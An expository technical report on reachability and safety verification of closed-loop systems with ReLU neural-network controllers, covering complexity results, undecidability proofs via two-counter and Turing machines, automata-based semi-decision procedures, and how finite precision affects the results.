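# Reachability of closed-loop systems with neural network controllers over bounded and unbounded horizons

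## The control loop, the unsafe states and the time horizon

A neural-network control system (NNCS) is a loop between a trained neural network, whose weights are fixed, and the thing it controls. The network takes in the current state of its surroundings (a drone's position and speed, say) and outputs an action. The action changes that state, and the network takes in the new one. Reachability analysis checks whether the loop, starting from some state in a permitted set, can reach another set, usually one its designers want it to avoid. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, say such systems are common in aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots. The literature has not settled on a name for them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses "neural feedback systems" in its title and lists "neural feedback loops" and "neural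 network control systems" as other names for the same thing.

### The loop as two functions

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write an NNCS as a pair (P, N). N is the controller, the network that maps the current state to an action. P is the plant, which other authors call the environment: it takes the current state and the action and returns the next state. States and actions are both lists of real numbers. From a starting state x₀ the loop then runs by two rules:

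uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

Substituting the first rule into the second gives a single function from states to states, x ↦ P(x, N(x)). Applying this function repeatedly produces a run of the system.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. The cart's state is its position p and velocity v, and once a second the network picks a force a between −1 and 1 newton. The plant then moves the cart to position p + v + a/2 and changes its velocity to v + a. If that would take the cart past an end of the track, the cart stops at that end. The network has no memory between steps, so the plant's state must include anything from the past that affects the next action.

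This model uses discrete time steps, so a state that the cart passes through between two steps does not count as visited. The network receives the whole state as input. Each state and action lead to exactly one next state, so the starting state determines the entire run. Akinwande and colleagues instead allow a disturbance at every step, which gives each state a set of possible successors. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) also adds noise to the sensor readings.

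### Which runs count

A reachability problem includes the control loop, an initial set X₀ of states where runs may start, and a target set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann take both sets to be polyhedra, which are sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. For example, the cart's states with position at least 9 and velocity at least 1 form a polyhedron.

It also needs a horizon, the number of steps over which a visit to the target set counts.

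- Bounded horizon k: is there a starting state x₀ in X₀ and a step number j, no larger than k, such that xⱼ lies in the target set?
- Unbounded horizon: is there a starting state x₀ in X₀ and any step number j at all, however large, such that xⱼ lies in the target set?

Akintunde and colleagues ask the reachability question for exactly n steps rather than for up to k steps. Asking it for each n from 0 to k answers the bounded question.

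Safety is the negation of reachability. A system is safe if, from every starting state, it stays outside the target set at every step within the horizon. The target set is reachable, and the system therefore unsafe, if even one starting state leads into it at some step within the horizon. A single such run proves the system unsafe, and anyone can check it by replaying it. A proof of safety has to cover every starting state, and even an interval as small as [0, 4] contains infinitely many.

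Some papers use "reach" for getting to a desired set of states. Akinwande and colleagues call a system safe only if every run avoids the unsafe set, which can differ from step to step, and also reaches a goal set within the horizon. In this report, the target set is always the set to avoid.

### ReLU networks are piecewise linear

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In most of the results that follow, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

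Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use a one-neuron function that shows what follows from this:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3

If x is below 1/2, then 2x − 1 is negative, the ReLU gives 0, and f(x) = 3. If x is 1/2 or more, the ReLU leaves 2x − 1 unchanged and f(x) = 2x + 2. The graph is flat up to x = 1/2 and then rises from height 3. Such a function is called piecewise linear, which means that its domain splits into finitely many polyhedral regions and the function is a linear map plus a constant on each of them.

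A network of ReLUs is also piecewise linear. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a ReLU active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Fixing which case holds for every ReLU reduces the network to a single linear map plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern of cases form a polyhedron, and a network with n ReLUs can have as many as 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs, so the upper bound is 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Their search finished on many of the properties they tried only because it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

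### A system small enough to check by hand

The following one-dimensional system will serve as the running example. Its state is a single number x.

- Plant: P(x, u) = x + u
- Controller: N(x) = −0.5 · ReLU(x − 1)
- Closed loop: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5 · ReLU(xₖ − 1)
- Initial set: every x from 0 to 4

At or below 1 the controller puts out zero and the state stays where it is. Above 1, each step halves the distance between the state and 1. The run from 4 goes like this:

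| Step | State | ReLU(x − 1) | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 0.375 | −0.1875 |

Three questions about this system will come back in later sections:

1. Can x be 1.5 or more at step 2?
2. Can x be 1.5 or more at step 3?
3. Can x ever exceed 4?

The table shows that the answer to the first question is yes, since the run from 4 is at 1.75 after two steps. That run drops to 1.375 by the second question's horizon, but this is not enough to answer "no", which has to hold for every start in [0, 4], and the table includes only one of them. The third question has no horizon, so a table covering finitely many steps could not settle it, even with a row for every starting state.

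### Terms for how hard a question is

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm halts on every instance with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with "yes" on every yes-instance but may run forever on the others. The standard example is whether a given computer program ever stops. An algorithm can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will.

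Decidable problems differ in the computing resources they need. Four complexity classes matter here. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

- NP: every yes-instance has a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take far longer than checking it.
- coNP: the same with the answers swapped, so that every no-instance has such a certificate.
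- PSPACE: an algorithm can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME: like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.

NP and coNP lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Hardness describes the worst case, and many individual instances are easy.

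### A single pass through the network

Without the plant and the loop, the reachability problem is to decide whether a given ReLU network maps some input in a set X to an output in a set Y, where linear inequalities describe both sets. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. The claim is true, but their proofs of membership in NP and of NP-hardness both had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired.

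The hardness half starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The network adds up the values of all its clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could quickly say whether the network can produce this sum could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

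This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. Katz and colleagues therefore added a small ReLU circuit to each input x, meant to keep x within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. The circuit computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are zero, so 0.5 meets the requirement. Sälzer and Lange replaced the circuit with max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

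The other gap was in the argument for membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, to be guessed and then checked by running the network and looking at the output. They did not explain why a suitable input should have a short description, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Fixing this pattern reduces the problem to a linear program, a system of linear inequalities over real variables, which can be solved in polynomial time. A standard theorem about linear programs also gives the missing bound on the size of the input.

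The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed bound, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, because only a bounded number of activation patterns need checking. Otherwise, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The safety version, deciding whether every input in X gives an output outside Y, is coNP-complete.

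### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a system and a target set and returns a verdict. It is sound if every "safe" it returns is true. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and never raises a false alarm. (Katz and colleagues use "sound" more strictly, for a method whose verdicts are right in both directions.)

Testing is an example of an unsound method. Suppose a verifier tries to answer the first question about the running example by simulating the starts 0, 1 and 2. After two steps the states are 0, 1 and 1.25, all below 1.5, so the verifier reports "safe", but the run from 4 is a counterexample. Everett points out that sampled trajectories can miss reachable states, and a finer sample makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

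A failure of completeness occurs when a verifier cannot prove a true claim, such as the claim that x is below 3 at step 1. This claim is true because the highest state after one step is 2.5. A verifier that works with ranges starts with x between 0 and 4, computes that the action lies between −1.5 and 0, and adds the two ranges to conclude that the next state lies between −1.5 and 4. That conclusion is correct, but the range contains 3, so the verifier cannot report "safe". The upper bound of 4 comes from pairing the state 4 with the action 0, although the controller's action at 4 is −1.5. The verifier should return "unknown", which loses the user time but gives no false assurance. "Unknown" is one of the three verdicts of α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe.

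### What the loop adds

Results about a single pass through the network do not by themselves carry over to the closed loop. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that certain ACAS Xu networks never issue a "clear of conflict" advisory when an intruder is close and on a collision course. This rules out one bad output, but whether two aircraft end up too close after twenty advisories depends on how they move between advisories, which the network does not model.

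The loop also compounds any looseness in the bounds over time, because the network's outputs influence its next inputs. Everett calls this a fundamental challenge. In the running example, the range-based verifier bounds the state between −1.5 and 4 after one step. Repeating the calculation from that range gives −3 to 4 after two steps, although the true states have by then shrunk to the interval from 0 to 1.75. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still named scalability as the central obstacle, because exact solvers do not scale to large networks and faster ones are too imprecise.

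An exact method avoids the looseness by treating k steps of the loop as one long computation containing k copies of the network. With n ReLUs per copy, the number of activation patterns can grow to 2 to the power nk, but it remains finite for a fixed k and a piecewise-linear plant. With an unbounded horizon, the number of copies has no limit, and Schilling and Zimmermann proved that the problem is undecidable even if the plant only stores the controller's output as the next state.

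## Why no algorithm answers the question for an unlimited number of steps

Schilling and Zimmermann prove undecidability by turning computer programs into control loops. They start from a very simple kind of program and build a ReLU network that carries out one step of it. The plant feeds the result back to the network, which then carries out the next step, and the loop repeats. The loop enters the target set if and only if the program stops, so an algorithm for reachability could also determine which of these programs stop, which no algorithm can do.

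### Two-counter machines

The programs in the proof are two-counter machines. A two-counter machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. A third number, the program counter pc, gives the current line. There are four instructions:

- INC(i): add 1 to counter i and go to the next line.
- DEC(i): subtract 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and go to the next line.
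- JZ(i, ℓ′), short for "jump if zero": if counter i is 0, go to line ℓ′, and otherwise go to the next line.
- STOP: halt. This instruction stands on the last line and nowhere else.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at 0. At any moment the triple (pc, c₀, c₁) describes it completely and determines the next triple. Here are three small machines, named after what they do:

| Line | Halting machine | Cycling machine | Growing machine |
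|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | INC(0) | INC(0) | INC(0) |
| 1 | DEC(0) | DEC(0) | JZ(1, 0) |
| 2 | JZ(0, 4) | JZ(0, 0) | STOP |
| 3 | INC(1) | INC(1) | |
| 4 | STOP | STOP | |

The halting machine raises counter 0 to 1, lowers it back to 0, and then jumps from line 2 to line 4 because the counter is zero. Its run is (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), which takes three steps and skips line 3.

The cycling machine differs only in the jump on line 2, which leads back to line 0. After three steps it returns to (0, 0, 0). Each triple determines the next, so it repeats the same three steps forever.

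The growing machine adds 1 to counter 0, jumps back to line 0 because counter 1 is zero, and adds 1 again. Its run begins (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0). No triple repeats, so looking for a repetition would not reveal that the machine runs forever. A person can still tell that it does, because no line of the program changes counter 1, so the jump on line 1 always happens and the machine never reaches line 2.

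### Why the halting problem is undecidable

The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine ever reaches its STOP line. An argument that goes back to Alan Turing shows that no algorithm can do this for all programs in an ordinary programming language. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always determine correctly whether that program halts on that input. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program text p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

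Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, so this argument applies to them even though they look too weak for it. Schilling and Zimmermann take this result from a 1967 textbook by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. A program's whole memory can be packed into one counter, because a string of bits can be read as a number, and several numbers a, b and c fit into a single counter as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. Adding 1 to a means doubling the counter, and a is 0 exactly when the counter is odd. A short loop of INC, DEC and JZ instructions can double a counter or test whether it is odd, using the other counter as scratch space. A block of INC instructions at the start loads the program's input. The computation is extremely slow, which doesn't matter here because the halting problem sets no time limit.

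### A network that carries out one instruction

The network has three inputs and three outputs, one each for pc, c₀ and c₁. It must map the machine's current triple to the next one. The construction relies on every number involved being a whole number.

The network must first work out which line the machine is on. For each line ℓ except the STOP line, it contains a detector:

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − pc))

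The outputs of the two inner ReLUs add up to the distance between pc and ℓ. If the distance is 0, a is 1. If it is 1 or more, the outer ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so a is 0.

Each detector feeds a small group of neurons that carries out the instruction on the detector's line. Schilling and Zimmermann call this group a gadget. These are the formulas for instructions on counter 0, which leave c₁ unchanged in all three cases.

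| Instruction on line ℓ | New pc | New c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | pc + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | pc + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | pc + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)·z, with z = ReLU(a − c₀) | c₀ |

The ReLU in the DEC gadget keeps the counter from falling below zero. In the JZ gadget, z is 1 only when the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is 0, because a − c₀ is zero or negative if a = 0 or the counter is 1 or more. When z is 1, the formula gives ℓ + 1 + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1) = ℓ′, the line to jump to. If the machine is on line ℓ but the counter is above zero, only the a term remains, so pc goes up by 1. The gadgets for counter 1 work the same way with the counters exchanged.

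If a gadget's detector outputs 0, all its formulas return the inputs unchanged. This is necessary because every neuron computes on every pass, so all the gadgets run in parallel and none can be skipped.

A machine with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, since STOP needs none. On each step one gadget produces the new triple and the other k − 2 return copies of the old one. The output layer adds up all the results and subtracts the input k − 2 times, which leaves the new triple alone. For the halting machine, k is 5. At (1, 1, 0), where the DEC instruction is due, the sum works out like this:

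| | Detector | pc | c₀ | c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 0, INC(0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 1, DEC(0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Line 2, JZ(0, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 3, INC(1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Three times the input | | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Output | | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the next pass the input is (2, 0, 0). The detector for line 2 outputs 1 and the counter is 0, so z is 1. The weight on z is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the gadget for line 2 outputs 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 as the new pc. The other three gadgets each output 2. The four outputs sum to 10, and subtracting 3 · 2 gives 4, the STOP line. In the cycling machine, the weight on z is 0 − 2 − 1 = −3, so the new pc is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

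Once the machine is on its STOP line, every detector outputs 0. All k − 1 gadgets then return copies of the triple, and the output layer subtracts k − 2 of them, so the triple no longer changes.

For the growing machine, the whole network fits into six lines, because most of the copies cancel:

a₀ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc) − ReLU(−pc))

a₁ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − 1) − ReLU(1 − pc))

z = ReLU(a₁ − c₁)

new pc = pc + a₀ + a₁ − 2z

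new c₀ = c₀ + a₀

new c₁ = c₁

This takes (0, n, 0) to (1, n + 1, 0) and then to (0, n + 1, 0). The network has seven ReLUs, not counting neurons that only carry a value from one layer to the next, and its state still grows without limit.

### From the network to the theorem

The plant, P(x, u) = u, only copies the network's output into the state. The initial set contains the single state (0, 0, 0). The target set is the polyhedron of all triples in which pc is k − 1, the number of the STOP line, and neither counter is negative. The loop's state after j steps is the machine's triple after j steps, so the loop reaches the target set if and only if the machine halts.

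Suppose some algorithm solved the reachability problem for every NNCS. One could then determine whether any two-counter machine halts by mechanically constructing its network and running the algorithm on it. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

The theorem is about methods that must work for every network. Some individual loops are still easy to decide, and a few lines of reasoning show whether each of the three machines above reaches its target.

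It also follows that no algorithm can take every network's weights and compute a number of steps after which a loop that has not yet reached the target set never will. If such an algorithm existed, running the loop for that many steps would answer the question, which no algorithm can do. A loop that has stayed out of the target set for a billion steps may still enter it on the next one.

Before this proof, reachability was known to be undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants, even without a controller, but the question remained open for simple plants. Schilling and Zimmermann's plant is about as simple as a plant can be, so restricting the plant does not make reachability decidable as long as the controller can be any ReLU network.

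### How small the network can be

The proof uses a simple network with integer weights, three inputs and three outputs, which starts from one known state. The target can be just that one output equals a given number, because reaching it depends only on the value of pc.

The depth does not depend on the machine either, because a longer program adds gadgets side by side, which makes the network wider but no deeper. In the conference slides *Reachability for neural-network control systems*, Schilling (2023) counts three layers for the detectors, three for the gadgets and one for the final subtraction. The subtraction is the output layer, which leaves six hidden layers. The formulas above use a shorter detector and need only three hidden layers: one for the ReLUs inside the detectors, one for the detectors themselves, and one for z and the ReLU in DEC.

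People at that conference suggested looking at networks with a single hidden layer, and Schilling and Zimmermann's paper shows that these are also enough, because the loop can replace depth. They place the layers of the deep network side by side in one wide hidden layer, as separate tracks. On each step of the loop, every track computes its own layer and passes the result to the next track through the plant's state. After seven steps, the values have gone through all the tracks, and the result is what the deep network would have computed in one pass.

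In between, the tracks hold intermediate values, and one of these could land in the target set by accident. To prevent a false hit, Schilling and Zimmermann add seven more state variables that start at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The 1 moves one place per step and returns to first place every seventh step. The new target set also requires the 1 to be in first place. The shallow network needs a larger state than the deep one because the state has to carry everything that passes between the tracks. The number of inputs and outputs therefore grows with the program, whereas the deep version always has three.

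Schilling's slides include the same theorem, with the same copying plant, for decision-tree controllers. These controllers choose an action by comparing one variable at a time with a constant.

### An earlier proof with a Turing machine's tape

The result is older than this proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) sketches a proof that unbounded reachability is undecidable for a neural network acting on a piecewise-linear environment. The journal version, published under the same title (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), gives the full proof.

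The proof simulates a Turing machine directly. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. A head sits over one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table determines from the current state and the symbol under the head which symbol the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right. In this proof the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, with 0 for an empty cell.

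The tape is infinite to the right, but the state of a control loop is a fixed-length list of numbers, so Akintunde and colleagues store the tape in decimal digits. The loop's state has four entries: the machine's internal state, a number L for the tape to the left of the head, the symbol under the head, and a number R for the tape to the right. The first digit of L after the decimal point is the symbol next to the head, the second is the one beyond it, and so on. R stores the symbols to the right of the head in the same way.

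Suppose the tape reads 1, 2, 1, 0, 2 with the head on the middle cell. Then L = 0.21, the symbol under the head is 1 and R = 0.02. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the entries change as follows:

- New L = (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221. The written symbol becomes the first digit and pushes the others back by one place.
- The new symbol under the head is the first digit of R, which is 0.
- New R = 10 · 0.02 − 0 = 0.2. The first digit is gone and the others have moved up.

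The tape now reads 1, 2, 2, 0, 2 with the head on the fourth cell, as it should. A move to the left works the same way, with L and R swapped.

Multiplying and dividing by 10 are linear operations, and choosing among finitely many table entries is piecewise linear. Finding the first digit of R is harder because it requires rounding 10R down to a whole number. Rounding down jumps at every whole number, whereas a ReLU network computes a continuous function. But the digits of R are only ever 0, 1 or 2, so 10R never falls between 0.222... and 1 or between 1.222... and 2, and the network's output can rise from one digit to the next within those gaps.

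Two pairs of neurons can compute the first digit of R from x = 10R. In the first pair, one neuron computes y = ReLU(3x − 4), which is 0 for x ≤ 4/3 and at least 2 for x ≥ 2. The other computes ReLU(1 − y), which is 1 when x begins with 0 or 1, and 0 when x begins with 2. The second pair separates values of x below 1 from the rest in the same way. The first digit is 2 minus the sum of the two pairs' outputs.

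Akintunde and colleagues number the machine's internal states so that the halting state has the highest number. The target is then a single inequality on the first entry of the loop's state, and the loop satisfies it at some step if and only if the machine halts.

They give two versions of the system. In one, the network always outputs the same action and the environment carries out the Turing machine's steps. In the other, the network computes the next state and the environment copies it, as Schilling and Zimmermann's plant does. So the problem stays undecidable if either the controller or the environment is linear, as long as the other is piecewise linear.

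The two proofs put the unlimited memory that a general computation needs in different places. In the two-counter proof, the state consists of whole numbers that can grow without limit. In the tape proof, L and R stay below 0.3, but the number of digits they need can grow without limit. A computer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits allows neither, which affects whether the theorem applies to a particular system.

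### Where the idea comes from

The trick of storing a tape in the digits of a number came to neural-network control from older work on dynamical systems and on recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their inputs.

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) considers rules that act on a sequence of symbols that is infinite in both directions. Depending on the few symbols around a marked point, a rule replaces some of them and shifts the whole sequence left or right. If the left half of the sequence gives one coordinate of a point and the right half gives the other, the rule becomes a piecewise-linear map of the plane. A Turing machine is such a rule if its internal state is included in the sequence. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a given point ever lands in a given region of the plane.

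Moore contrasts this with chaos. A chaotic system is hard to predict because small errors in measuring its starting point grow until the prediction is useless. In the standard example, a map that stretches and folds the plane, someone who knew the starting point exactly could predict the future by reading later and later digits of its coordinates. Moore's systems have no such shortcut even when the starting point is known exactly, and in general the only way to find out what they do is to run them. Moore also describes a physical version, in which a particle bounces between a finite number of parabolic mirrors.

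Jordan Pollack argued in 1987 that a finite recurrent neural network could carry out any computation. His network multiplied neuron values with one another, and he conjectured that this was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, showed that weighted sums are enough. Their neurons use a clipped version of the ReLU, which also caps the output at 1. The network stores a counter with value s as a binary fraction with s ones after the point, so 3 becomes 0.111. Adding 1 to the counter changes the stored value q to q/2 + 1/2, and subtracting 1 changes it to 2q − 1. To test for zero, a neuron computes 2q and clips it, which gives 0 if the counter is empty and 1 otherwise. By their rough estimate, fewer than 100,000 neurons can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

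In the same paper, they concluded that no algorithm can decide reachability for such networks, specifically whether a given neuron ever takes the value 1. They noted that the question is decidable if every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself. They expected it to be decidable for purely linear neurons too, based on a conjecture in number theory. The clipped neuron, like the ReLU, combines switching with linear arithmetic. They found it remarkable that the question is undecidable for the clipped neuron when it seemed decidable for switching or linear arithmetic alone.

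A year later, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, reduced the number of neurons to 1,058 and sped up the simulation so that its running time is proportional to the Turing machine's. They write the tape in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves gaps between the possible numbers and lets a single neuron read the first digit. The decimal digits 0, 1 and 2 in the tape proof by Akintunde and colleagues serve the same purpose. The 1992 network is universal, so its weights stay fixed and the program is encoded in the starting state. Even for this one network, no algorithm can tell from the starting state whether the computation will end.

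The closest earlier work to the two-counter proof is Hyötyniemi's *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). His neurons are ReLUs, and his programs consist of increments, decrements and conditional jumps. Each variable has a neuron that holds its value, and each line of the program has a neuron that is active when that line is due to run. Each jump needs two more neurons. A program with two variables and three lines, which copies a number from one variable to the other, takes seven neurons. Schilling and Zimmermann instead store the line number as a single value, so they need only three state variables for a program of any length. They acknowledge that a recurrent network is in effect an NNCS without a plant, and describe the value of their own encoding as mainly pedagogical. Hyötyniemi already noted that other questions about such systems, including whether they are stable,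 are also undecidable.

### What a step-by-step search can still find

Some undecidable problems, such as the halting problem, are still semi-decidable. From a single starting state, an algorithm can run the system until it enters the target set. With infinitely many starting states, an algorithm cannot run each one separately, so it has to handle whole sets at a time.

For piecewise-linear systems, an algorithm can decide whether the loop reaches the target within a fixed number of steps. If the possible inputs to a ReLU network form a polyhedron, its possible outputs form a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant has the same property, the algorithm can compute the exact set of states that the loop can be in after each step and check whether this set overlaps the target. Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general result using automata instead of polyhedra.

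An automaton reads a word one symbol at a time and has only finitely many internal states. A Büchi automaton reads infinitely long words, and accepts a word if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. A real number written in binary, with a sign, a point and endless digits, is an infinite word. The automaton reads several numbers in parallel, one digit of each at a time. For example, it can check that one number is a copy of another by comparing their digits position by position.

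Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2022 that for every ReLU network there is an automaton that accepts exactly the matching pairs of inputs and outputs. Schilling and Zimmermann require the plant to be what they call ω-regular, meaning that some automaton accepts a state, an action and a next state exactly when the action takes the plant from the first state to the next. Joining the network's automaton to the plant's gives an automaton for one step of the loop. Joining k copies of that automaton gives one that accepts a pair of states exactly when the loop leads from the first to the second in k steps.

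The search then tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each k, it builds this automaton, restricts the first state to the initial set and the second to the target set, and checks whether the automaton still accepts any word. This check always finishes because the automaton is a finite graph, and it accepts a word exactly when some path leads from its starting point to an accepting state that lies on a cycle. If the target is reachable in some number of steps, the search eventually reaches that number and halts with "yes". Unbounded reachability is therefore semi-decidable for ω-regular plants.

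The method also covers sets that are not polyhedra. For example, the initial set could be all the natural numbers, since an automaton can check that every digit after the point is 0.

The ω-regular plants include what Schilling and Zimmermann call multi-mode linear maps. Such a plant has finitely many modes, each with its own matrices A and B and vector c, and the next state is Ax + Bu + c. Linear inequalities on the new state and the action then determine the mode for the following step, and exactly one mode must qualify. Schilling and Zimmermann mention that such maps can describe adaptive cruise control. The automata can multiply a variable by a constant but cannot in general multiply two variables, so a plant whose next state depends on the product of position and speed is not ω-regular.

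The running example from the previous section has a linear plant, so the search applies to it. To determine whether x can ever exceed 4, the search checks k = 0, then k = 1, and so on, finding nothing each time and never stopping. In fact x can never exceed 4, because the controller never pushes x upwards, but the search cannot establish this. The search also runs forever on the growing machine, for the same reason.

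No algorithm can return "safe" on every safe system and never on an unsafe one. If such an algorithm existed, running it alongside the search would decide reachability, because one of the two would always halt. But reachability is undecidable for these systems. Any sound verifier will therefore fail to return "safe" on some safe systems, however much time it has.

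## Checking whether the undecidability result applies to a given system

The undecidability theorem concerns the class of ReLU controllers as a whole and assumes that the loop stores and computes with exact real numbers. Whether it matters for a particular drone or cart depends on how general the reachability question is, how the loop stores its state, how much noise acts on it, and what kind of plant it has.

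### One system or a whole class

For one fixed closed loop, initial set and target set, the answer to the reachability question is either yes or no. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is therefore correct, so the problem is trivially decidable for a single system. Finding out which program is correct can still be hard, but sometimes a short proof is enough.

In the running example, the fact that the controller never pushes x upwards settles the third question for all steps at once.

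*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) considers a more realistic system, a neural network that drives a car straight along a highway. The paper gives a safety proof over an unbounded horizon, using a formal logic for programs that control physical systems. The proof leaves the car's parameters as symbols, so it holds for many cars, and it yields arithmetic constraints on the controller. An engineer can verify a trained network against these constraints or use them to block unsafe actions while the car drives. The paper also reports a significant gap between its model and the case study's simulator, so the proof does not establish that the car is safe in the simulator.

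The theorem does apply to a general-purpose tool that accepts any ReLU network its users load.

Some questions also have a bounded horizon once the task is described fully. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models an encounter between two aircraft under ACAS Xu, which begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. The controller acts once a second, and the paper assumes an encounter lasts at most 20 seconds, so the question covers only about 20 decisions. The 20-second limit is an estimate, and some encounters could last longer, because aircraft flying in the same direction at the paper's speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second separate by only 100 feet per second. A safety proof that relies on such a limit also needs a proof that the limit holds.

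### Range and precision

Both undecidability proofs need unlimited memory, either in the size of the numbers or in their digits. A loop whose state has a bounded range and finite precision has no such memory, because its state can take only finitely many values. Each state determines the next, so every run eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats the same cycle. An algorithm can therefore decide reachability by following the run from each starting state until it enters the target set or repeats a state.

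The number of states can still be enormous. Three 64-bit numbers have 2¹⁹² possible bit patterns, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 2 × 10⁴¹ years to check them all. Three 8-bit numbers have 16,777,216 patterns, which a laptop can check quickly.

Memory is less of a problem than time. The algorithm only has to store the starting state, the current state and a step counter, which take 192 bits each, plus the working memory for one pass through the loop. It doesn't have to store the states it has visited, because a run that has stayed out of the target set for 2¹⁹² steps must have repeated a state. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because a loop with S state variables can store S cells of a Turing machine's tape, one per variable, and a ReLU network can carry out the machine's steps.

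The plant must also have finitely many states for this argument to work. This is true if the plant is itself a program, such as a simulator or a game. A real drone's position varies continuously, so the argument does not apply to it, even if its controller uses low-precision numbers.

Rounding only the controller's input is not enough to rule out the undecidability result, because the plant's state still varies continuously. For example, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, divide the state space into boxes and add a network layer that passes on only which box contains the state. The network then chooses one action per box, which makes the reachable states easier to enclose but does not make the plant's state discrete.

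### When a proof over the reals fails for the deployed code

Finite precision makes the question decidable, but it can change the answer. Suppose the running example starts at 4 and the target set is x ≤ 1. In exact arithmetic, the state after k steps is 1 + 3/2ᵏ, which is always above 1, so the system is safe.

In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighboring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻⁵² apart. After 52 steps, the state is three of these gaps above 1. Step 53 should bring it to one and a half gaps above 1, which the computer cannot store, so it rounds to two. Step 54 brings it to one gap. Step 55 should bring it to half a gap, which rounds to zero, so the state is exactly 1 and the loop has entered the target set.

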